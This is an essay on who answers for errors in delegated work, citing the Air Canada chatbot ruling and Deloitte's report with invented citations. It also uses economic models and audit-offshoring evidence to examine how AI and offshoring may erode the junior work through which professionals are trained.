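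Insurance could cover losses from AI mistakes, but some insurers are wary. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude AI-related claims. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not a single AI fault that caused 10,000 losses at once. Similarly, 20 audit firms that use the same model could all miss the same forged statement. Offshore teams make their mistakes separately, so those mistakes are easier to insure.

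### Air Canada and Deloitte

Lawyers and auditors have professional rules about who answers for delegated work. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia had to decide the question for an ordinary company. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

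Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". He applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation and found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's statement accurate. The statement was misleading, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

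If a call-centre worker in another country had given Moffatt the same answer, the airline would have been in much the same position. The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline offered little evidence, including on how the chatbot worked. But the case shows that a company can be liable for putting a source of wrong answers on its website, even when no one can point to an individual who made the mistake. The tribunal did not have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever supplied the chatbot.

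Deloitte's Australian firm got into similar trouble with a client. The federal employment department had hired it for about A$440,000 to report on the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. In 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, found that the published version cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations were unaffected.

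The mistake was the same as the Chicago lawyer's, but there was no judge and no opponent with a reason to look up the sources. Deloitte did what an accountable firm does, but only after an outsider who happened to know the field had caught the error. The refund covered part of the report's price and was not tied to any losses the error might have caused people who relied on it. A refund clause of this kind would also have applied if a junior consultant or a subcontractor had invented the references.

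### How jurors treat delegated work

Delegating work may increase the damages a firm pays if it loses in court. *The Effects of Offshoring Audit Tasks on Jurors' Evaluations of Damage Awards* (Daugherty, Dickins and Fennema, 2014) reports an experiment in which potential jurors set damages against an auditor after a failed audit. They awarded more when the auditor had sent tasks to India than when it had done them in the United States, regardless of how much judgment the tasks required.

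That second result is a reason to think the jurors were reacting to offshoring itself, because if they had worried about quality, they should have objected more to sending away the difficult work. They may have seen offshoring as a way of saving money at investors' expense, or simply distrusted workers abroad. The researchers tested only India and warned that the result might not hold for other countries. Real jurors also deliberate together and hear evidence for days.

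Experiments on blame for AI-assisted work have mostly concerned doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults read descriptions of a doctor who followed or rejected an AI system's advice and harmed a patient. They judged the doctor less harshly for following advice to give the standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the system recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not similarly reduce blame. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly if an AI had flagged it than if no AI had been used.

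In auditing, Libby and Witz (2024) found in *Can Artificial Intelligence Reduce the Effect of Independence Conflicts on Audit Firm Liability?* that a conflict of interest did a firm less harm with mock jurors when the firm had used AI in its work. So AI does not carry a fixed penalty like the one that work sent to India carried in the earlier experiment. None of these studies directly compares an offshore team with a model, and public attitudes to AI may have changed since. The radiology result does apply easily to the Chicago lawyer. If her firm's software had marked the citation as unverified and she had filed it anyway, a jury would probably judge her more harshly than if the firm had no such software.

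### Signing without being able to check

The person who signs off on delegated work may be accountable in name only. The sociologist Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compared human operators of automated systems to the part of a car built to absorb a crash, because they take the blame for failures they had little control over. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight expected of them. On this view, the human signature protects the supplier and the institution.

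A lawyer who files an invented citation has no grounds to complain that the system made her a scapegoat, because she could have checked it in a minute. CourtListener, a free service of the nonprofit Free Law Project, can compare a citation with more than 18 million others and flag it if there is no match. At least one state's court rules now require filings to include verification that the authorities in them exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

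Other errors take her more work to catch. Hicks points out that a real decision may not support the point it is cited for, and finding out takes a careful reading. Another decision may since have overturned it, which a commercial database will show. The hardest errors to catch are in the argument. In recent tests that Hicks describes, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that the client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case will notice. Dennis Kennedy, in an essay that appeared on Legal Tech Monitor, similarly complains that when AI rewrites his work, it removes distinctions that only he can restore, because only he knows what was there before. If the Chicago lawyer took over the case last week, she may be unable to judge the argument, whoever drafted it.

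She may also have too much material to read. Opinion 512 allows her to test a tool on a sample. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 documents and she checks 100 chosen at random, finding no errors. She can then be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, which still allows for nearly 300 wrong documents. To be equally confident of a rate below 0.1%, she would have to check about 3,000 and find no errors. A sample will catch a model that is often wrong, but it will probably miss a single privileged letter that the firm should not have handed over.

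Audit partners have always signed for work in large audits that they did not personally check. Their accountability is still considered real because a senior reviews the junior's work, a manager reviews the senior's, and each could have done the work they review. Offshore centres kept this arrangement, with a US reviewer at the end. Even if the partner could not check every task, someone in the chain of reviewers could. Delegating to AI weakens that chain if reviewers lack time or attention, or if the firm no longer has people who learned the work by doing it.

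There is still a case for holding a signer responsible for work she could not have checked, because she could have refused to sign. A firm that must pay for errors also has a reason to choose better tools and keep competent reviewers. But liability works this way only if the person who pays is the person who made the choice, and it does little for anyone the error has already hurt. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The convicted client, who had the most at stake, was probably the least able to check the testimony.

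An employee whose firm expects her to sign 200 AI-drafted filings in a 40-hour week has 12 minutes for each. Her employer made careful checking impossible. Federal Rule 11 partly accounts for this by normally making a law firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. In Brinsa's example, the court spared the firm because of its policy and training, which are easy to show a judge, but the time its lawyers had to open the cited cases would have been better evidence.

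## How junior work pays for the training of experts

Reviewers who can tell a sound file from a bad one mostly learned how by preparing such files as beginners. Before AI could do any of this routine work, economists had explained how beginners exchange it for training. Several have since asked what happens to that exchange when AI does the work instead.

### The exchange

In an invented example, a first-year auditor's testing is worth $80,000 a year to her firm, which pays her $55,000. Her seniors spend $20,000 worth of their time teaching her, so the firm gains $5,000. The $25,000 she gives up in pay is in effect her tuition. She comes out ahead if the training raises her later earnings by more than that.

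*The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, says a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that comes to $800,000 to $1.2 million before discounts and overheads.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) that firms hired beginners in order to turn them into seniors. In his account, partners often had to redo a first-year's work, and the output was a byproduct that offset some of the cost of training. If he is right, a firm still has a reason to hire beginners after AI takes over their work, provided it can keep them once they are trained.

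### Why nobody simply sells the training

Firms can struggle to keep the staff they train, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. Suppose an audit firm spends $60,000 training an auditor, which makes her worth $20,000 a year more to any audit firm. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her the whole $20,000. Her firm must then match the offer or lose her, and either way it does not get its $60,000 back. Firms therefore spend too little on teaching skills that rivals can hire away. They risk less by teaching client-specific knowledge, which is worth little to a rival that does not serve the same client.

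In Becker's analysis the worker has a good reason to pay for general skills herself, for example by accepting a lower wage. But a beginner seldom has much money, and a bank cannot repossess what she has learned if she fails to repay a loan.

A contract for the teaching would not work well either. Much of what a senior passes on is tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully put into words. If a firm promised to teach the auditor to recognise a suspicious explanation, no court could tell whether it had kept the promise. Her promise to pay later is just as weak if she is free to leave. The two sides therefore exchange work for teaching a little at a time.

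### Garicano and Rayo's model

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models this trade with two players. An expert has knowledge that is useful in any firm and can pass it on at any speed. A novice starts with no knowledge and no money, and cannot borrow. In each period they can exchange knowledge for money, and then the novice produces output that depends on what he knows so far. He can leave at any time with everything he has learned, so he stays only for what the expert has not yet taught him.

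The expert therefore teaches more slowly than she could. Until the training ends, the novice hands over everything he produces.

A simplified version with continuous time shows how long this takes. Suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $300,000 a year, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. On the first day, the firm teaches the novice enough to produce $110,000 a year. He could leave at once and earn that indefinitely, which is worth $1.1 million today. Or he could work for ten years without pay and then earn $300,000 a year indefinitely. Those earnings would be worth $3 million in ten years, which is also $1.1 million today, so he is just willing to stay.

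Call the length of training T, a trained lawyer's yearly output H and the discount rate r. To keep the novice from leaving, his output has to grow at the rate r until it reaches H. This growth exactly offsets the discounting, so every year of his work has the same value today, He^(−rT), and the firm's profit is

profit = T × H × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of work, but each year is worth less because the novice starts at a lower level. Profit is highest when training lasts T = 1/r, which is ten years in the example. The novice then starts at H/e, about 37% of full output, where e is Euler's number (about 2.72). Garicano and Rayo (2017) call this the "1/e rule". The firm teaches the first 1/e of the knowledge for free, and the novice earns the rest by working. The discount rate r changes how long training lasts but not the starting share.

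Garicano and Rayo's *Training in the Age of AI* (2025) adds AI to the model. AI raises the skill a novice needs to be useful, because the firm can get simpler work from a machine. Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI may also make fully trained workers more productive, which would give novices more reason to stay.

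The expertise leverage ratio compares the two effects by dividing the output of a fully trained worker by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Garicano and Rayo prove that when the ratio is above e, training is at least as profitable as before AI.

The 1/e rule explains why the threshold is e. Before AI, the firm already trained the novice for free until he could produce 37% of a trained worker's output. If AI alone produces less than that, it replaces only work below the level the novice reaches through free training, so he can still pay for the rest of his training as before.

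Suppose AI alone can produce $80,000 worth of legal work a year and raises a trained lawyer's output to $400,000, a ratio of 5. The novice starts at $147,000, training still takes ten years, and the firm's profit rises from $1.10 million to $1.47 million.

If AI alone can produce $200,000 worth and a trained lawyer still produces $300,000, the ratio is 1.5. The firm has to train the novice up to the $200,000 level for free before he is useful, and then has only the remaining knowledge to sell. Because this ratio is below the threshold, training lasts ln(ratio)/r years, or 4.1 years here, and profit falls to $0.81 million. The table adds two more cases, and all the cases are calculated from the simplified version.

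| | AI alone produces | Trained lawyer produces | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's profit, in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | – | $300,000 | – | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| Above the threshold | $80,000 | $400,000 | 5 | 10 years | $1.47 million |
| Below it, experts gain | $200,000 | $400,000 | 2 | 6.9 years | $1.39 million |
| Below it, experts do not gain | $200,000 | $300,000 | 1.5 | 4.1 years | $0.81 million |
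| AI nearly matches experts | $270,000 | $300,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | $0.28 million |

A ratio below e removes the guarantee, but training does not necessarily stop. At a ratio of 2 the firm still earns more than it did before AI, because trained lawyers have become so much more productive. In the last row, the firm would stop hiring novices if recruiting and settling in each one cost $350,000. Garicano (2025) warns in his lecture slides, *AI and the Future of Talent*, that collapse is most likely where these onboarding costs are high.

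The simplified version counts the full value of a novice's work even if he only just outperforms AI. If clients paid only for the improvement over AI, training would be less profitable than the table shows.

The ratio is hard to estimate for a real profession. Kellogg Insight suggests that a company compare the output of a highly trained person using AI with the output of AI alone. When Epoch AI tested models on its own office work, it would not have accepted any of their output unedited. By that standard, AI alone produced almost nothing of value, so the ratio was very high. It could drop quickly once AI drafts no longer needed repair, so a profession might look safe until shortly before the drop.

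### Ide's model

Garicano and Rayo model one expert and one novice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a whole economy, where experts differ in skill and novices compete to work for the best. In the model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each expert who produces needs a fixed set of routine tasks done, some by machines and the rest by several novices. A novice who works alongside an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert in the next period.

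Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each expert needs four novices to produce. Only 25 experts can produce, and they are the best 25, because novices accept lower pay to learn from them. Each of the 25 passes on their skills to four novices, who become the next generation of experts.

If machines take over half of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only two novices instead of four. The best 25 experts then employ 50 novices, and the other 50 go to the next 25 experts, who could not find staff before. Output rises at once because twice as many experts are working. All 100 novices still have jobs, but half of them now learn from less skilled experts and will pass on what they learned.

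The cost shows up later. Assume that skill follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far ahead of the rest, with a tail exponent of 4, and leave aside the machines' own cost and productivity. The model's equations then give these levels of output:

| Generation | Four novices per expert | Two novices per expert |
|---|---|---|
| When automation arrives | 100 | 168 |
| First after | 141 | 200 |
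| Second after | 200 | 238 |
| Third after | 283 | 283 |
| Fourth after | 400 | 336 |

If a generation lasts 20 years, the economy that automated loses its lead after 60 years, or later if the machines are highly productive. That is a long time to rely on a model, and AI will presumably change again well before then. Ide's result is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because it shows that entry-level employment can look healthy while the quality of training falls.

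Automation can also lower the total discounted income of present and future generations, because pay cannot fall below zero. Novices would pay to work for the very best experts if they could, but they have no money and can only offer their labour. A leading expert who replaces two novices with a machine therefore ignores most of what they would have earned later from her teaching.

These results assume that novices learn only by working alongside an expert, that every routine task teaches them equally well, and that each expert still needs more than one novice after automation. They also assume that the supply of exceptional skill never runs out, which allows growth to continue. The most important assumption is that an expert can run only one project at a time. If AI saved her enough supervision time to run two, she would again employ four novices, and nothing would be lost. If she could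 run three, the best skills would spread faster than before.

Ide considers this case and finds the early evidence on generative AI more consistent with fewer novices per leading expert than with larger operations. The assumption that beginners learn from people near them has better support. Ide cites research on a Fortune 500 firm which found that younger engineers who sat with experienced colleagues received more feedback and later wrote better code.

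### Whether the shortage corrects itself

A shortage of experts should make experts more expensive, and firms might then train beginners again. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which this happens. Firms give tasks to seniors and juniors, and each working junior has a fixed chance of becoming a senior. If AI makes workers more productive, firms need fewer people and freeze junior hiring. Some years later they run short of seniors and hire many juniors. If the rise in productivity is large enough, hiring swings this way several times before it settles.

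In the long run, the number of juniors a firm needs per senior depends only on how quickly people learn and leave, not on how productive they are. If 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and each junior who stays has a 10% chance of qualifying that year, the firm needs 0.1/(0.8 × 0.1) = 1.25 juniors per senior to replace the seniors who leave. If AI doubled the speed of learning, the firm would need only 0.63 juniors per senior.

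This is reassuring about the firm's future but less so about people who graduate during a freeze, whom Friebel and colleagues call a "lost cohort". It also assumes that juniors keep learning from whatever tasks remain. Garicano and Rayo worry that those tasks will be too difficult for a beginner to do profitably.

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) reaches a gloomier conclusion without assuming that anyone has trouble borrowing. In its model, workers choose between a career in which junior work leads to senior work and one that needs no experience. Automation lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Suppose the two halves of the first career pay $40,000 and $60,000 a year, and a dollar in the second half is worth 50 cents at the start. The career is then worth $70,000 at the start. If AI is 10% cheaper than a junior, the model's wage equations give pay of $36,000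 and $64,400. Total pay rises slightly, but the career is now worth only $68,200, so fewer people choose it.

Total output can then fall, because the people who leave would have produced more on the career ladder. This happens only when AI is barely cheaper than the juniors it replaces. If AI cost a quarter as much as they did, the same equations would give $10,000 and $151,000, and a career worth $85,600. Asriyan and colleagues also found that American industries in which robots and software mainly replaced junior tasks later lost more jobs. That fits the mechanism, although the job losses could have other causes.

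### If the routine work goes abroad

All of these models concern machines, so applying them to offshoring is an inference. In Garicano and Rayo's model, the value of a novice's work depends on how cheaply the firm can get it elsewhere, and offshore work is more expensive than AI. The first-year auditor's testing was worth $80,000. If a centre in India does it for $30,000 and costs the firm $20,000 more to oversee than she does, her testing is still worth $50,000 to the firm. If AI does it for almost nothing with the same extra oversight, her testing is worth only about $20,000, the cost of teaching her.

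Firms have more reason to train beginners at home when it is expensive to oversee the alternative, whether that is a vendor or an AI model. A firm that gets better at managing its vendor therefore has less reason to train its own beginners. Offshore staff also become more skilled with experience, so the standard that beginners at home have to beat rises over time, as it does with AI.

In Ide's model, the effect of offshoring on training depends on who works alongside the expert. If the offshore worker is in close contact with her, that worker is the novice and learns her skill. The world then has as many experts as before, but more of them live abroad. If the offshore worker receives only files and instructions, as a machine would, nobody learns her skill.

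In the model of Asriyan and colleagues, buying junior work abroad at a fixed price has the same effect on home wages as automating it. A substitute does harm when it is barely cheaper than the juniors. That describes many offshoring projects better than it describes AI, since the studies of offshored software found savings about as often as they found none. On this model, offshoring that saved little money could have discouraged people from entering a profession more than a very cheap AI would.

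### Lower starting pay

The most obvious remedy is for beginners to accept lower pay. When AI cuts the value of the auditor's testing to $20,000 and teaching her costs $20,000, the firm breaks even only if she works for nothing. If her testing were worth any less, she would have to pay the firm. Garicano and Rayo's novice already works for nothing, since he hands over everything he produces.

Beginners can also compensate the firm for their training by working longer hours. Fudenberg and Rayo (2019), in *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, show that the firm's best contract makes apprentices work inefficiently hard. Ide mentions junior investment bankers who work 100 to 110 hours a week. But the extra hours compensate the firm only if the work is valuable, so beginners lose this option too if a machine can do the work in minutes.

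The strongest argument against cutting junior pay comes from Asriyan and colleagues' model, in which low junior pay drives people away from the career. Pay cuts would also favour beginners whose families can support them.

A wage floor can even improve training where training is still profitable. In the simplified version without AI, suppose the firm must pay the novice $50,000 a year. He has less reason to leave, so the firm can safely teach him more at the start. He begins at $142,000 instead of $110,000 and still finishes in ten years. The firm's profit falls from $1.10 million to $0.92 million.

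### Longer commitments

Kellogg Insight mentions an agreement under which the trainee works for lower pay for an extended period after training. In the last row of the table, the firm earns only $284,000 from training. If the trainee agreed to work three more years at $200,000 instead of $300,000, the firm would earn up to $300,000 more, before discounting.

If courts enforced such promises, novices could in effect borrow against their future earnings, which would remove the main obstacle in both Garicano and Rayo's model and Ide's. But the promise would bind only the novice. The firm keeps teaching because the novice could leave, and without that threat it could go on giving the novice routine work. An outside examination could help, to the extent that examiners can test judgment. Enforceable promises would do nothing about the problem that Asriyan and colleagues describe, because the workers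 in their model can already borrow freely and still dislike waiting for their pay.

### Clients paying for training

Clients have long paid for training without seeing it on the bill, because the hours they were charged for first-year staff included time spent learning. AI makes that cost visible by reducing the hours that can be billed. The American Bar Association already limits lawyers who bill by the hour to the hours they actually worked, so they can't charge for the time AI saves.

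A firm could charge clients for training, but a rival that trains nobody could charge less, win the client and then hire the trained staff. This is Becker's problem again, and no single firm can solve it. Silicon Continent proposes industry-wide consortia in which competitors share the costs and benefits of training. These would have to include nearly every firm that hires from the same pool of workers.

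The form of payment also affects how long training lasts. In the simplified version, before AI, suppose clients jointly pay the firm $30,000 for each year that a novice is in training. The firm gains by extending the training from ten years to 11. If clients instead pay $300,000 when the novice qualifies, the firm finishes the training in nine years. The single payment also costs clients less, about $122,000 in present value compared with $200,000.

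### Public subsidy

The same arithmetic applies to government subsidies. Silicon Continent praises a Singapore scheme, SkillsFuture, that refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment. Certification gives the firm some reason to teach, but the refund still pays for time in training. In the last row of the table, a firm that spends $350,000 to take in a novice loses about $66,000, so any subsidy larger than that loss would restart hiring.

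In Ide's model, a general subsidy for hiring beginners achieves little because every beginner already has a job. To work, a subsidy would have to lead the most skilled experts to take on more beginners than they need. That would mean subsidising the leading firms, which are usually the richest, and would be hard to defend politically.

Asriyan and colleagues show that in their model any policy that prevents the fall in output makes some workers worse off. People who are already senior when AI arrives gain the most, since they collect the higher senior wage without having worked for the lower junior one. A tax on them to support beginners would leave them worse off, though it may still be fair and later generations might well prefer it. Making borrowing easier can either reduce or increase the loss in the model.

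Public money could also pay for more education before the first job. Rayo proposes that universities teach general principles that let graduates produce more than AI alone from the start. The firm would then have less unpaid teaching to do. The idea has two weaknesses. In Ide's account, experts pass on their skill only at work, and the level that graduates must reach keeps rising.

Policymakers designing a subsidy also have to distinguish between firms that have stopped training people they will need and firms that expect to need fewer people. Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) separated these two kinds of cut in an experiment reported in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*. The first kind made up less than a third of the average cut in training. Its share was substantially larger in highly routine occupations and when a high proportion of tasks was automated, so a subsidy for training auditors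 is easier to justify than one for every apprentice.

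## What offshoring did to the training of auditors

Large audit firms began taking routine tasks away from their beginners in about 2007, long before AI could do them, but kept hiring beginners. Auditing therefore provides the best evidence on what people fail to learn when someone else does the junior work. A firm that stops hiring juniors and later runs short of good seniors may have too few people to promote, whereas audit firms still had juniors but had changed their tasks.

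According to Compliance Week, Brian Daugherty, one of the researchers behind the juror experiment, first heard of offshoring audit work in 2007, when KPMG described a pilot programme that sent low-risk, repetitive tasks to offshore offices. He and Denise Dickins then interviewed partners and found that all four of the biggest firms were doing something similar.

### How much junior work moved

*Implementing shared service centres in Big 4 audit firms* (Aschauer and Quick, 2024) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them partners, in seven European countries between 2015 and 2019. Shared service centres typically did 3 to 6% of the audit hours. One firm began by handing over about 30 tasks and later increased that to nearly 140. By 2024 some British firms were outsourcing 30 to 40% of their audit hours, according to ICAEW's *Trends in outsourcing and offshoring* (2024). Common examples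 of the outsourced work were bank reconciliations and the testing of transactions. These figures come from different firms and count different things, so they are a poor guide to how fast the practice grew. *Offshore Shared Services Center Usage by U.S. Big 4 Audit Engagement Teams* (Sherwood, 2025) used data on individual audits and found that nearly all of them relied on offshore centres, for a growing share of the hours.

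Even when an offshore centre takes only a small share of an audit, juniors can lose much of their work. Suppose first-years do 2,000 hours of a 10,000-hour audit. If the centre takes 6% of the total, or 600 hours, and all of that was first-year work, the first-years lose 30% of their previous work. They may lose some tasks altogether.

Offshoring both saves money and reduces training because it takes away simple tasks that novices used to learn on. A partner in Spain told Aschauer and Quick that first-years used to prepare confirmation letters, which ask outsiders such as a company's customers to confirm a balance, without having done it before. Centre staff prepare the letters continuously and are more efficient. Aschauer and Quick count it as a benefit that firms avoid the inefficient cycle in which novices learn a simple task and then move on to a harder one, but auditors have traditionally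 learned their job through that cycle.

The effect of offshoring is easier to isolate in Britain than in the United States. ICAEW reports that British firms' intake of trainees held up. American partners, by contrast, complained of a shortage of new accountants, which they blamed on low starting pay and the extra year of study needed for a licence. Saunders, Keune and Hawkins (2023) surveyed interns, their supervisors and staff auditors about what novices do. They attribute the changes in novices' work to new standards and better technology as well as to the offshore centres.

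### What partners told the regulator

For the PCAOB's *Insights on Culture and Audit Quality* (2024), the regulator's staff interviewed 15 audit leaders and 141 engagement partners at six firms (the big four, BDO USA and Grant Thornton). The staff wanted to know whether the firms' culture helped explain why inspectors had found more deficient audits since 2020, so offshoring was one of many subjects.

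One firm wanted all its US teams to give its centre about 20% of their audit hours. At another, the centre's hours rose by about 28% in 2023 to 84,000, roughly 6% of the hours the firm spent on audits of public companies and broker-dealers. Most of the work was still simple, but the centres were doing more testing of the controls that companies use to prevent errors.

Partners objected to the pressure to use the centres. They thought newer staff were losing basic skills and would have trouble reviewing work they had never done. "Our staff now will never see cash testing, as it is done offshore," one said, and expected the effect to show when those staff became managers. At three of the firms, some interviewees thought the centres were good for audit quality because they made routine work more standardised and consistent. Both opinions could be right, because a centre can produce better cash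 files this year while the firm's future managers become worse at judging them.

These are opinions, and nobody tested the staff. Everyone interviewed was a leader or partner who had risen under the old system, and they may overrate the work they did when they were young. The PCAOB does not say how many were worried about lost skills.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the same people said that beginners were less ready for their audits because they spent less time with colleagues in person than before the pandemic. Most also thought that watching others on an audit is the best way to learn professional scepticism, the habit of questioning what a company tells its auditors. If so, a first-year who does the cash testing alone at home may learn less than one who never does it but sits beside a good senior. Since the pandemic, many first-years have had neither the routine work nor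 a senior nearby, so partners would find it hard to tell which absence made them less ready.

The PCAOB also noticed that the firms where most of the interviewed partners had started their careers had the fewest deficient audits over three years, and the firms with the fewest such partners had the most. Long training inside one firm may produce better auditors, but it is equally possible that firms with problems hire more outsiders. The comparison covered only six firms.

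### Does preparing work make people better at reviewing it?

Two experiments tested the partners' worry on beginners. In Popova and Wright's *Taking on Too Much Too Soon?* (2018), novice auditors did two tasks in varying order. One was a traditional junior task, confirming what a company's customers owed it, which follows a fixed procedure. The other was reviewing another auditor's work, a harder task that offshoring now brings to novices sooner. Both the type of task and the order affected how well the novices did.

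*How Offshoring Can Impact Novice Auditors' Acquisition of Knowledge*, a 2015 conference paper that appears to describe an earlier version of the experiment, gives more detail. Novices who started with confirmations did only marginally better at first than those who started with reviewing, but they did significantly better after the two groups switched tasks. This supports the traditional order of training, although the groups were switching to different tasks, and reviewing may be poor preparation for confirmations.

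Carrasco (2016), in *The Effect of Off-Site Audit Work on the Judgment Quality and Development*, tested more directly whether doing a task helps people review it. She analysed the results of 67 master's students in accounting, who averaged less than eight weeks of audit experience. Half tested a fictional company's investments by comparing its records with the supporting documents, while the other half reviewed completed testing of the same investments. This first stage took about 23 minutes. Every student then reviewed the investment work for a different fictional company, in which Carrasco had planted eight errors.

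Five of the errors were mechanical, such as a missing sign-off or an adjustment with its debit and credit reversed. The other three were conceptual. In one, the auditor had signed off on checking the year-end value of an investment but had tested only its purchase price.

Carrasco also varied whether a manager was in the room. The manager worked on something else, and the students knew that she was a stand-in and would not review their work.

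| Earlier task | Manager in the room | Mechanical errors found (out of 5) | Conceptual errors found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing | No | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reviewing | Yes | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Preparing | No | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Preparing | Yes | 1.14 | 0.50 |

Carrasco's figures show that students who prepared the work first found more mechanical errors only when the manager was in the room, a condition her summary leaves out. Students who prepared the work and then reviewed alone did slightly worse than those who had only reviewed. Preparing did not help anyone find conceptual errors, which are harder to catch with a checklist.

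The sample was also small. The 14 students who prepared the work and had a manager present found 16 mechanical errors in total. At the rate of the students who had reviewed first with a manager present, they would have found about five, so the main result depends on about 11 errors. The pattern that Carrasco predicted was statistically significant for mechanical errors (p = 0.021) but only marginally significant for all errors combined (p = 0.077).

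She explains the manager's effect through social psychology, arguing that people concentrate harder when a superior is nearby and that concentration helps most on a familiar task. The students did spend about three minutes longer on the second review when the manager was there. If she is right, offshoring and remote work do more damage together than either does alone, because offshoring makes the task less familiar and remote work removes the superior who makes people concentrate.

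Participants in this experiment spent only 23 minutes testing investments, so the small effect does not show that a year of real practice would have a small effect. Carrasco says she could not test whether a gap in early experience lasts. A trainee may catch up within a few months, or the gap may grow as the work becomes harder.

### Learning between two offices

Firms often say that offshoring frees juniors for more interesting work, and Downey (2018), in *An exploration of offshoring in audit practice*, found that better opportunities for staff at home were one reason for it. But according to Aschauer and Quick's summary of her study, the auditors she interviewed said that staff at home often finished work that the centre had started. Finishing that work gives juniors neither the training they used to get nor the more interesting work that firms describe. In an accompanying experiment,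 people did worse when they thought the work was less important.

*Managing the offshoring of audit work* (2022), cited earlier for its finding that coordinators struggle to keep the teams at home and abroad aligned, also found that offshoring affected how auditors learned in both places.

The $3 million gap between the client's books and the bank statement is an example of how this could happen. Suppose a tester in India finds the gap and reports it to the coordinator, who asks the senior. The senior says that a deposit was in transit, and the coordinator passes this on. The audit is no worse, but the first-year at home never hears about the gap, and the tester gets the answer without the conversation that might have explained it.

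The effect on training may depend on how the centre works with the audit team. ICAEW describes two arrangements. In one, which firms call "ticketing", the team sends a routine task to the centre and the next available person does it. In the other, a named person at the centre joins the audit team. A first-year auditor at home can talk to that person about how the testing went, but ticketed work comes back as a finished file. One firm in the PCAOB's interviews has sent staff from its US teams to its centres and brought centre staff to the United States for a time.

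Distance can also reduce coaching. In an experiment described by NC State (2024), senior auditors reviewed a staff member's testing, which contained four errors. The researchers told some seniors that the staff member worked in their own office and others that the person was in an international one. They also varied whether the two were likely to work together on an audit again. Seniors were more likely to explain the errors and offer coaching when the staff member was local, and the prospect of working together again made an even bigger difference.

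Errors in the work prompt this coaching. If a first-year no longer does the testing, she makes no testing errors for anyone to explain to her. The person abroad who does make them gets less explanation than she would have had. So part of the training is lost when the work moves abroad, especially if the centre assigns a different person each year.

### Does a reviewer need to have done the work?

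The partners' worry about cash testing amounts to an argument, which Carrasco supports with a theory of learning. It ranks mental skills from remembering facts, through applying a procedure, to evaluating somebody else's work, and holds that people need the lower skills to acquire the higher ones. For auditors, the argument goes like this:

1. A reviewer has to judge whether the preparer did the work properly and whether the results support the conclusion.
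2. To judge this, the reviewer must know how the task tends to go wrong.
3. People learn how a task goes wrong by doing it.
4. Juniors do not do the tasks that their firm sends to a centre.
5. The rest of their work and training does not teach them the same thing.
6. These juniors will therefore be worse reviewers when they become seniors and managers.

A checklist can replace some of the knowledge that the argument requires of reviewers. For example, it can include a step to request the next month's bank statement whenever a file explains a gap as a deposit in transit. A reviewer who has chased a missing deposit might request it without the checklist, and might also notice when the amount looks odd for that company. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that nobody has thought to list.

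Some evidence suggests that being close to the work helps. Carrasco cites earlier studies in which staff auditors caught more mechanical errors than seniors did, and seniors caught more than managers. This supports the idea that people learn about errors by doing the work. But the managers had presumably done the routine work as juniors, and they were still worse at spotting its errors. If the skill fades within a few years, a manager who never had it is not as far behind as the partners fear.

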